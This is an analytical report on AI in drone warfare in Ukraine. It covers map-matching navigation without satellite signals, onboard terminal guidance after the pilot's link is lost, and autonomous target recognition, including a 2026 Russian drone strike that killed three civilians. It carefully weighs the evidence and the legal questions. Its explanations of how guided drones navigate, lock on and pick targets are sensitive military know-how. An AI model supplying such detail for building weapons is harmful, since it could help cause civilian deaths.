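Deng and Sentis tested map matching on 55 km of recorded flights around Austin, Texas. Their software ignored matches on buildings because its elevation map held only the height of the bare ground, so matches on roofs would have caused errors. The average error was 5.9 m. However, they processed the recordings after the flights, gave the software the correct starting position, and simulated the motion data by adding random errors to satellite positions. Their most accurate image matcher was too large for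 the small Jetson computer they tried, though a smaller one ran in about an eighth of a second.

A drone that has gone a long time without a position fix may have to search a map of a whole city for its location. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes software that matches the arrangement of buildings below the drone with a public database of building outlines. The software found the drone's location on all seven flights when it searched within 9 km, and on five of the seven when it searched within 12 km, an area with up to 277,000 buildings.

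| Test | Length of each flight | Altitude | Ground | Error with map | Error without map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | 0.5–1.4 km | below 25 m | town, forest, fields | 5–13 m | 8–53 m |
| Sharma | 1.2–3 km | 60–150 m | city, suburb, farmland | 2–6 m | 8–15 m |
| Deng and Sentis | 2.8 km on average | varied | in and around Austin | 5.9 m on average | over 50 m in more than half of frames |
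| Terlizzi and Fathian | 0.4–3.2 km | about 100 m | housing and commercial areas | 4–41 m | not reported |
| Train García and colleagues | 36 km | not stated | not stated | 31 m | about 360 m |

Train García and colleagues ran the longest test in the table on recorded data after the flight. They also tested terrain-height matching this way, on a 187 km route, and got an average error of 239 m. They describe these errors as about 0.1% of the distance flown, which is misleading because an error limited by map fixes doesn't grow with distance.

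The company also flew a 10 kg drone against real jamming and spoofing at Jammertest 2025, a trial in Norway. The drone detected the false satellite position, stopped using it and stayed on its planned route. It did so by matching pictures of ground it had already flown over while satellite navigation was working, which is easier than crossing unfamiliar territory.

### Ukraine's long-range drones

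In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, officials from Ukraine's defence ministry describe strikes up to 200 km behind the front. The drones compare camera images of roads, rivers and the contours of the land with satellite images loaded before the flight. The ministry says an operator flies the drone at first and the onboard systems take over at the designated target area, so the drones may not cover the whole 200 km by map matching. It gives no figures for navigation error.

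The ministry's description fits the principle, since a drone that keeps getting good fixes can estimate its position as accurately after 200 km as after 20. But the published tests are weak evidence for flights of that length. Most covered a few kilometres, and Sharma's drone flew at 2–4 m/s, so a 200 km trip would take almost 14 hours even at its top speed. Real long-range flights are faster and cross more varied terrain and weather. A successful strike is also weak evidence that a drone can navigate on its own, because it might have had satellite signals or an operator for most of the way.

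The accuracy a drone needs depends on its target. An error of 30 m may be acceptable for a large fuel depot but not for a vehicle, which the drone would have to find with its camera after arriving.

### Where the camera fails

A picture filled with water contains very little to match. *VISTA* (2025) compared several methods of recognising places from the air, and the established ones all discarded the parts of flights over water. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) found larger heading errors around a river in one city. The Ukrainian ministry can still use rivers as landmarks because a river's bends are useful when the banks are in the picture.

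Snow can have a similar effect. *One year in a forest* (2026) tested three visual navigation methods on a ground robot and found that flat, featureless snow was the main cause of drift. The effect was weaker on ploughed roads. The problem is probably smaller for drones, whose wider view may still include roads and the edges of woods.

One part of a wheat field looks like another, so over farmland the software may find no match or a false one. Sharma's odometry had its largest error over farmland, 15.3 m, although map fixes reduced it to 2.7 m. Rows of similar houses can cause the same problem when a drone has to search a large area.

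Thermal cameras can replace ordinary cameras, which are of little use in the dark. In *Lights Out*, Allen and Greeff (2026) matched thermal images from night flights with a 3D map made from daytime pictures. After they subtracted any constant offset, the error was about 2.2 m over 6.5 km of flights. They processed the images after the flights. The large errors occurred where the images had few clear outlines.

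Cloud and fog are worse, because they can block the camera for both odometry and map matching. If a drone without a camera view drifted by 4% of the distance flown, 10 km of thick cloud would add 400 m of error. Terrain-height matching could continue because it uses radar, but it needs hills, and much of the land around the front in Ukraine is fairly flat. The drone could fly below the cloud if the cloud base is high enough.

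The angle of the camera also matters, since most stored images show the ground from directly above. *SatFix* (2026) estimated positions from single slanted drone pictures with a median error of 46 m, and only 17% of the estimates were within 10 m. A drone in flight can combine many pictures with odometry, so its error should be smaller.

Finally, the ground may no longer look like the map. Leaves fall, farmers harvest crops, and shelling destroys buildings. In *VISTA*, the established methods became much less accurate when they compared flights from different seasons. New construction can do more harm than a missing match. Deng and Sentis warn that a large building absent from the map can produce a position that is consistent from point to point but wrong. Maps of building outlines or ground height are less sensitive to the season, but they also go out of date when buildings change.

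### Maps come from outside

A drone that navigates by map matching still depends on outside data, which it receives before launch. Satellites or aircraft take pictures of the ground, and someone aligns them with coordinates and copies them to the drone. Sharma used Google Earth images, and Terlizzi and Fathian used building outlines published by Microsoft. For two test flights in places without accurate height data, Werner and colleagues used AI models to estimate the heights of trees and buildings from aerial photographs.

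Storing the maps is easy. A strip of land 200 km long and 10 km wide covers 2,000 km², and a black-and-white image of it at one pixel per square metre takes up about 2 GB uncompressed. At Sharma's resolution of 0.3 m per pixel, it would take up about 22 GB, which still fits on an ordinary memory card. The limit is the choice of area, because a drone that drifts or turns outside the strip has no map to match against.

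A force could therefore copy maps of a whole region in advance and keep using them after losing its data centers. The maps would go out of date sooner where the ground changes quickly, as in heavily shelled areas, unless the force could still get new pictures.

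## Finishing an attack after the operator's link is lost

An ordinary FPV drone often loses the pilot's signal just before it reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen, software on the drone tracks it in the camera picture, and the drone keeps flying toward it even if the signal fails. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, compares this to an aircraft's autopilot because the pilot hands over control for one phase of the flight. Ukrainians call it "last-mile" targeting, although it usually covers only a few hundred metres.

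### From the pilot's choice to the impact

The pilot flies the drone by hand to the target area and searches the video for a target. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the onboard computer took control. One program followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept locating the truck's edges.

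A basic tracker can follow a truck without identifying it as one. It stores the patch of the image that the pilot marked, then searches each new frame near the patch's last position for the area that resembles it most. The search is quick because the truck moves only slightly between frames. The tracker passes the truck's position in the image to the flight software, which steers toward it. None of this uses the radio, so if the link fails, the pilot's screen goes blank but the camera, tracker and motors keep working.

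More advanced trackers use trained models to distinguish types of object, which helps them keep tracking a target that is partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Kostiuk and colleagues consider simpler methods better for terminal guidance because they are fast and run on cheap hardware. Their source is the maker of VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian module that relies mainly on the simpler methods, so the comparison isn't neutral.

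A trained model can also correct the pilot's aim. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a system trained on motorcycles, cars and other vehicles, which adjusted the point he marked to fit the vehicle (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). This helps when the picture is shaky, but it could shift the aim to the wrong vehicle if two are close together.

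With VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections until the link fails. After that, nobody can correct the drone's course or call off the attack. A drone flying at 20 m/s takes 20–25 seconds to cover 400–500 m. If an ambulance stopped beside the target during that time, the drone would continue the attack.

### Why the link fails so close to the target

In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone closes from 1,000 m to 250 m from a jammer, the jamming it receives becomes 16 times as strong, while the signal from a pilot 10 km away hardly changes. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within roughly 200–300 m, according to CSIS. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, reports that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module can guide a drone for the last 400–500 m. In principle, that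 lets the pilot choose the target before the worst of the jamming begins.

Terrain can cut the link even without jamming. Suppose the pilot's antenna is 10 m high and 10 km from the target, and a row of 15 m trees stands 200 m in front of the target. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes about 15 m above the target. A drone that descends one metre for every ten it flies forward will drop below that line 150 m before impact. A second drone can relay the signal from higher up, but crews don't always have one.

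Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too, the commander of the country's drone forces told CSIS. Even when the link holds, CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck driving at 36 km/h moves 20–30 m. A direct analogue video link should have a much shorter delay, so the figure probably applies to relayed connections. An onboard tracker avoids the delay because it processes the video on the drone.

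Terminal guidance can't help if the link fails before the pilot has chosen a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained of this problem in the summer of 2024. Russia had placed jammers along the front line, not just near likely targets, so crews struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch.

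### How a tracker loses its target

A well-known failure involved Russia's Lancet-3, a one-way attack drone. Footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but the Institute for the Study of War found no case in it of a Lancet going after a camouflaged target. Western experts were already questioning whether the drone could recognise objects reliably.

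One possible cause is that the tracker gradually drifts onto the background. The target grows and changes shape in the picture as the drone gets closer, so the tracker has to keep updating its stored image of the target. If each update includes a little more of the background, the tracker may eventually follow the background instead of the vehicle. The Lancet footage fits this explanation, but a steering fault could look the same.

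A distant target is harder to track because it takes up less of the picture. At 500 m, a camera with a 90-degree field of view sees a strip 1,000 m wide. If the picture is 640 pixels across, a six-metre truck is about four pixels long. That may be enough to follow a dark spot on a pale field, but it is hard to tell a truck from a shed with so few pixels. At 100 m the truck is about 19 pixels long. Enlarging the picture on the pilot's screen adds no detail, so the drone needs a better camera or a narrower lens.

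This fits a May 2025 complaint from a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years. He called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 m and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. He said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. By October 2026 at least some crews had much better equipment. In *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it, and now without an operator"), Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026) quote a soldier who says the AI spots targets a kilometre away that a person might miss.

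Even when the tracker works, the drone may not destroy its target. According to CSIS, VGI-9 can bring a drone to a tank but can't guarantee a hit on a weak point. Crews also have to choose between a day and a night camera before the flight. Kostiuk and colleagues add that manufacturers tune each module to one type of drone, so soldiers can't move it to another type in the field.

### Where the success rates come from

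In March 2025 CSIS reported that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. In interviews, several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these figures. CSIS doesn't say how many flights the figures were based on or who recorded the results. The companies sell the equipment, and the soldiers may have been repeating a figure already in circulation.

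The definition of success was also loose. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expect a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which usually means somewhere on a tank or trench. A drone can meet that standard without disabling the tank. It isn't clear whether the interviewees judged drones without the guidance by the same standard.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the pilot. Elsewhere in the paper, front-line operators put the success rate without guidance at 10–15% for most missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Going from 10% to 80% would multiply the success rate by eight, but going from 50% to 70% would multiply it by only 1.4. CSIS summarizes the improvement as "three to four times", which fits only the top of its 10–20% range. If units gave the first modules to their best crews, part of the apparent improvement came from the crews' skill.

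In early tests of the TFL-1, all ten drones hit their targets. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules, then reported that about half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the same figures, but it is also second-hand and may not be independent. The Fourth Law's chief executive claimed in September 2025 that the module made drone strikes two to four times as effective, according to Litnarovych in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

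| Source | Who supplied the figure | Number of attacks | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | military and company interviewees | not stated | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| CSIS | front-line operators | not stated | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for skilled pilots | not stated |
| Velhan, tests | not stated | 10 | not tested | 100% |
| Velhan, combat | a pilot in the brigade | 20 | not stated | about 50% |
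| Litnarovych | the maker | not stated | not stated | 2–4 times as effective |

Twenty strikes are too few for a precise estimate, and ten hits are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. At a rate of 75%, the middle of CSIS's range, a crew would get ten hits or fewer only about 1.4% of the time. The Nemesis result is therefore some evidence that 70–80% was too high for that brigade, though these were its first attempts with a new device.

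The two percentages may be based on different groups of drones. Suppose a third of all drones launched never lock on to a target because of jamming, a fault or a failed search, and three-quarters of those that do lock on hit it. The success rate is then 75% for drones that lock on and 50% for all drones launched. Neither source says which group its figure covers.

Lost links also make success hard to measure. When the picture disappears before impact, the pilot can't see whether the drone hit, so another drone has to watch. Crews may notice an explosion on a tank more often than a miss in a forest, which would make the hit rate look too high. Comparing guided attacks with ordinary ones could also make the guidance look worse than it is, because pilots may save guided drones for attacks they couldn't make by hand. Mex told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 km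 away without the guidance.

Mex's account is evidence that the guidance can work in a difficult attack, but it describes only one success. Reuters did not name the system he used. Four months earlier, the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua had covered the TFL-1's launch and quoted praise for it from the commander of what appears to be the same brigade.

None of these sources describes a comparison group. A fair test would randomly assign drones with and without guidance to the same crews, count every launch, and have someone outside the unit judge the results. About 30 drones in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 15% to 50%. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year and could easily afford such a test. It may have run one and kept the results secret.

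The fact that many units bought the guidance doesn't confirm success rates of 70–80%, because it would be worth buying at much lower rates. A TFL-1 costs less than a tenth as much as a typical FPV drone. If it adds 10% to the cost of each drone, it pays for itself once the success rate rises by a tenth, for example from 15% to 16.5%. At 50%, a crew would need an average of two drones per hit, compared with six or seven at 15%. The guidance also takes less skill to use than manual flight, and CSIS reports training times of between 30 minutes and a day.

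### Replacing the radio with a cable

While developers were improving their trackers, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact and can change targets, aim at a weak point or call off the attack. The drone emits no radio signal that would reveal it. It can also fly along a trench or into a building, where a radio drone would probably lose contact.

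The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and it limits the range. Kostiuk and colleagues give ranges of 5–15 km for the drones that appeared in 2024 and 10–25 km for later Russian ones, with some reports of 50 or 65 km. Ukraine began experimenting with cable-guided drones in 2022 but had trouble increasing production, and Russia expanded faster.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that machine vision wasn't ready. Russian developers had begun building fibre-optic drones alongside their work on machine vision, probably so that they wouldn't have to wait for it to mature. A Ukrainian company commander said his side was now concentrating on fibre-optic drones too. The institute concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Its evidence was largely press reports, combat footage and remarks by individual developers rather than measured success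 rates, but it included failures that the makers had little reason to advertise.

Fibre-optic drones have since become far more common. Ukraine's forces received almost as many in less than four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its use of these drones shows that onboard guidance hasn't made the cable obsolete.

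Better radio links are another alternative. According to *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026), Russia now connects some long-range drones in mesh networks, where each drone can relay signals for the others, and uses them for precise strikes on Kyiv.

A fibre-optic drone needs a pilot for the whole flight, whereas terminal guidance frees the pilot shortly before the end. In *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* ("Even though the Russians are jamming communications"), Babych (2026) cites a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics who argues that such functions let one operator control more drones. The software saves little of the pilot's time if it takes over only for the last 20–25 seconds. It would save much more if the drone could also fly itself to the target area.

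### How many drones have terminal guidance

The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled only about 0.5% of that year's production. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, estimates a slightly higher total of about 2.2 million drones, which gives much the same share.

By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. About 20 brigades were using the TFL-1. Ukraine's military expected to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. If there were 50 guidance systems with 5,000 drones each, which is probably generous, that would make 250,000 drones, or about 8% of the 3 million.

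Other accounts suggest wider use. DroneXL (2026) described last-mile targeting as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. In August 2026 an analyst with Ukraine's RAID drone regiment said a considerable share of the country's current drones could lock onto a target. He gave the example of the Hornet, an attack drone controlled through Starlink, which can use its lock to finish the attack if the signal drops in a steep dive. "Standard practice" may mean that most units have some guided drones, which wouldn't contradict the Reuters report. Neither DroneXL nor the analyst gave a number, and no total for 2026 appears to be public.

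Ukraine has changed how it buys the technology. At first, units added modules to drones they already had. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy began mass production of an FPV drone with the TFL-1 built in. The state approved another such drone for official purchase in April 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*), and DroneXL described a similar deal with one of the largest FPV producers in July. Ukraine also signed contracts for about $8 billion worth of drones in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*), though that total includes drones without terminal guidance.

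Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target chosen by its operator. Ukraine is also putting the technology into interceptors, drones that attack other drones. The defence ministry says its systems automate up to 95% of an interception, leaving the operator only to choose the target. This figure does not measure how often the interceptors hit their targets.

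The Institute for the Study of War's conclusion that these drones weren't in use at scale is therefore out of date. Its doubts about their reliability are harder to dismiss, because makers and armies have published little data. Engineers still disagree with some of the marketing. One told Le Monde that reliable performance was "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially against soldiers on foot.

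In most of these systems a person still chooses every target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones in Ukraine"), reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last part of the attack. A force that used terminal guidance alone would therefore need a working link and someone to choose a target for each attack. If a model in a distant data center made those choices and was cut off, only the drones that had already locked on could still attack, and they would finish in less than half a minute.

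## Recognising and choosing targets without an operator

A drone that has only terminal guidance can't attack until a person marks a target. If its onboard model can also find targets, the drone needs neither a pilot nor a distant computer after launch. Ukrainian investigators believe a Russian drone of this kind killed three people in July 2026. Even software with a low error rate in tests can be wrong about most of the targets it selects in a place where real ones are rare, and without a data link nobody can call off the attack.

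### From a camera picture to a target

CSIS divides target recognition into three steps. Detection finds objects of interest in the image, classification estimates what each one is, and tracking follows it from frame to frame. Terminal guidance already includes tracking, so only detection and classification are new. Most modern detectors do both at once and output a box around each object, a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

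The developer or the crew sets a threshold, and the software ignores every object that scores below it. Suppose the camera sees five tanks and five tractors. For the class "tank", the software gives the tanks scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the tractors 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.45 flags four tanks and two tractors. Raising it to 0.75 excludes both tractors but leaves only three tanks. Because the scores overlap, every threshold misses some tanks or flags some tractors. Better training or a sharper camera can reduce the overlap.

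A low detection threshold makes sense in software that marks objects for a pilot, because the pilot can quickly dismiss a tractor. If the drone attacks whatever it flags, the threshold is the last check before an attack. Good results from software that assists pilots are therefore weak evidence that the same software could safely attack without one.

A detector's score depends on the pictures used to train it, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the object has a 90% chance of being a tank. A detector trained without pictures of combine harvesters may classify one as an armoured vehicle and give it a high score.

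Ukrainian developers have extended the distance at which drones recognise targets from 300 m to an average of about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, according to CSIS. The extra distance lets a drone find its target before flying within range of a portable jammer. A drone flying at 20 m/s has 50 seconds left to fly if it recognises its target at 1 km, compared with 15 seconds at 300 m.

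These distances come from interviews, and "recognise" can mean several things. In the 1950s John Johnson, a US Army scientist, studied how much detail people needed to make out objects in an image. In modern terms, they needed about two pixels across an object's narrowest side to notice it, eight to tell a truck from a tank, and thirteen to tell one type of tank from another. By that standard, a camera that can just distinguish a truck from a tank at 1 km could detect either one at 4 km. Software may need more or fewer pixels than people do, but it also needs more detail for finer distinctions.

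The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that finds targets by itself. The company told CSIS that the module locks on from 1 km and works without an operator up to 3 km away. The targets it recognises include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. These claims come from the maker and don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters more than range if no person checks the target.

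### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of vehicles that are military. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 vehicles.

| Military vehicles | Number present | Correctly flagged | Other vehicles wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
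|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The detector is the same in every row. It is 90 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a non-military one, so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 90. If one vehicle in ten is military, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 10 to 1. If one in a thousand is military, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 11.

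The top row could describe a stretch of front line that most civilians have left, although the real proportion of military vehicles there may be much higher. The bottom row is closer to a city, where every flag is wrong if a street contains no military vehicles.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more targets. Suppose it lowers the share of military vehicles found to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.05%. In the city, the detector would then flag about six military vehicles and five others, so 55% of its flags would be correct. At the front, 99% would be correct, but the detector would miss 400 of the 1,000 military vehicles, up from 100. Missed targets hurt the attacker, while most false alarms hurt civilians, which gives the attacker a reason to set the threshold too low.

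The danger also grows with the length of the search. If a drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, a single false alarm can lead it to attack a civilian vehicle. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the drone has a 95% chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle after passing 300 of them. With a rate of 0.05%, the chance is 14%.

Software can reduce random errors by requiring a detection in several frames. The benefit is limited because errors in successive frames are correlated. A van that looks like an armoured vehicle in one frame will probably still look like one a thirtieth of a second later.

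The rates in these examples are only illustrations. Armies and manufacturers publish little about false alarms in combat, and a rate measured on test pictures may not apply to the next battlefield.

### Changed conditions and decoys

Fog, rain, snow and darkness can make ordinary and infrared cameras much less useful, according to CSIS. Radar and acoustic sensors can sometimes replace them, though each has limitations. Cities are difficult too, because buildings and clutter can confuse even advanced sensors and trained operators.

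Bad conditions waste drones if they only cause missed targets, but they are worse if they cause more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate in the first example tripled to 3%, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 91% to 77% at the front and from 8% to 3% in the city.

Decoys are meant to cause false alarms, and both armies use inflatable tanks and imitation artillery. CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys and camouflage that deceive people, yet also lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both can be true, because a model can learn to recognise a known decoy from enough pictures of it, but a new design may fool the model until its developers retrain it. Defenders can also change the appearance of targets and decoys faster than the weather does, so last month's error rate is a poor predictor of next month's.

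If an area contains ten real guns and thirty decoys, and the software can't tell them apart, three-quarters of the attacks will hit decoys, however well the software recognises the shape of a gun. A pilot with a working link might notice that a gun never moves or that no soldiers go near it. A drone on its own relies only on the few seconds of video it records on its way in, unless its developers have trained it to look for such signs.

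### The strike on a Zaporizhzhia gas station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone had selected its final target without a human pilot. Kramer's sources were Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

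The drone was a Molniya, which resembles a model airplane. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises Kramer's report and adds some details. These drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, which costs a few hundred dollars, inside the drone.

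Ukrainian officials said the computer had no encryption, so they could read its contents. They found stored images of terrain, which the drone could use for map matching, and code showing which types of object it was supposed to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

From this, the investigators inferred that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and that software chose the exact target once the drone arrived, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

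Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account.

| Evidence | Who examined it | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage of the drone that killed three people | Ukrainian investigators | It does not appear in the New York Times report |
| Two similar drones that did not explode | Ukrainian investigators and New York Times reporters | The reporters photographed the computer inside |
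| Make of the computer | Ukrainian investigators, then Nvidia from the photographs | Nvidia confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin |
| Terrain images and code | Ukrainian investigators | Officials described them to reporters |

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones by radio. They don't show that software chose the targets, because a drone without an antenna could also fly to stored coordinates and crash there. The terrain images are evidence of navigation. The Jetson is stronger evidence of target selection, since Russian drones can do map matching on cheaper boards, but a developer might still have used it only for map matching. Only the code bears directly on target selection, and outsiders know about it mainly from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia.

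Other reports make the account more plausible. The expert Serhii Beskrestnov had already described Molniya drones without control antennas, according to the Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that conventional detectors might not give early warning of such drones. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, so they can't detect a drone that sends none. Ukraine says Russia has been testing the drones over the city since May.

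Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, told Kramer that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She had earlier been sceptical of such claims, saying in an interview about her paper, GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that full autonomy was still far from deployment at the front.

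Even if the investigators are right, "guided entirely by AI" overstates what the software decided, because people chose the gas station. If the software could choose only among objects there, its choice was close to picking an aim point on a target that people had already selected. If it would have attacked propane tanks anywhere along its route, it had much more freedom. The published descriptions suggest the narrower case, but the size of its search area isn't public.

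### Ukraine's tests and earlier claims

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), the recently ousted defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but hadn't mass-produced it. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks. Fedorov was in a good position to know about the tests, but he was also a leading advocate of robotic warfare and gave few details.

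The Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a particular target, lock onto it and finish the attack with or without a pilot. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they were using it, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. An army may therefore already own drones that can attack alone, even if its crews supervise them.

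Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an earlier case to New Scientist. He said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found in a given area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place near Chasiv Yar, and the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

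All these accounts of the 2024 test go back to Kokhanovskyy, so they don't corroborate one another. The drones sent no video, so someone else would have had to observe the deaths. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) reports that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia inflicted with no human in the loop, which does not rule out an earlier Ukrainian case.

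In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's then government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel described weapons that could attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". It didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself or killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to order any attack. The case is weak evidence of an autonomous killing, but it shows that drones marketed with autonomous functions were in use before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

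### What recognition leaves undecided

Classifying a target correctly doesn't make an attack lawful. If the investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia drone, its software was searching for propane tanks at a civilian gas station, where such tanks are likely to be found, so perfect recognition would have made the drone better at hitting the station.

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, has three main rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

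A detector only estimates whether part of a picture resembles a certain class of object. A soldier who has surrendered and one who is about to shoot both belong to the class "person". Both armies in Ukraine also drive ordinary vans and pickups, so a van's appearance may not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. Judging proportionality is harder still, because it requires estimating who is nearby and how much the attack would help.

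Extra sensors can supply some of the information needed to choose a target. According to CSIS, the thermal camera on Skydio's reconnaissance drone can help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently or been abandoned. Software could use the same information to rule out some targets, but it still couldn't determine why the vehicle was there or whether its driver had just surrendered.

Some experts argue that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. As Kramer explains, their reason is that an unguided bomb or shell hits whatever is below it, while a drone can look before it strikes. This argument is strong if the drone replaces a shell the army would have fired at the same target anyway, but much weaker if the drone lets the army attack places it wouldn't have shelled because it knew of no target there.

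A data link allows an operator to judge targets but doesn't guarantee that they will. Molfar Intelligence Institute cites a 2025 study by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who warn that operators may trust a system's suggestions more than their own judgment. The problem gets worse when the system suggests targets faster than people can check them, and in the extreme case the operator simply presses a button. Molfar also cites research by the UN's disarmament institute, which found that effective control depends on training, display design and the time available, so a button that cancels the attack isn't enough.

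### Control after launch

Once the link is gone, nobody can supervise or recall the drone. Kokhanovskyy said, "There is no connection to the drone at all" (AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). During a 20-minute flight, which covers 24 km at 20 m/s, soldiers may surrender or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. The duty to cancel an attack has little effect if the attacker cannot find out that it should cancel or send the drone a command to do so.

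Supporters of such weapons reply that a person can exercise control before launch by limiting where the drone may search, for how long and for what. They add that an artillery crew can't recall a shell either. These limits also have a measurable effect on errors. A well-chosen area contains few civilian vehicles, which raises the base rate of real targets. A short time limit leaves less time for conditions to change. Searching for a distinctive class such as tanks should produce fewer false alarms than searching for trucks or people.

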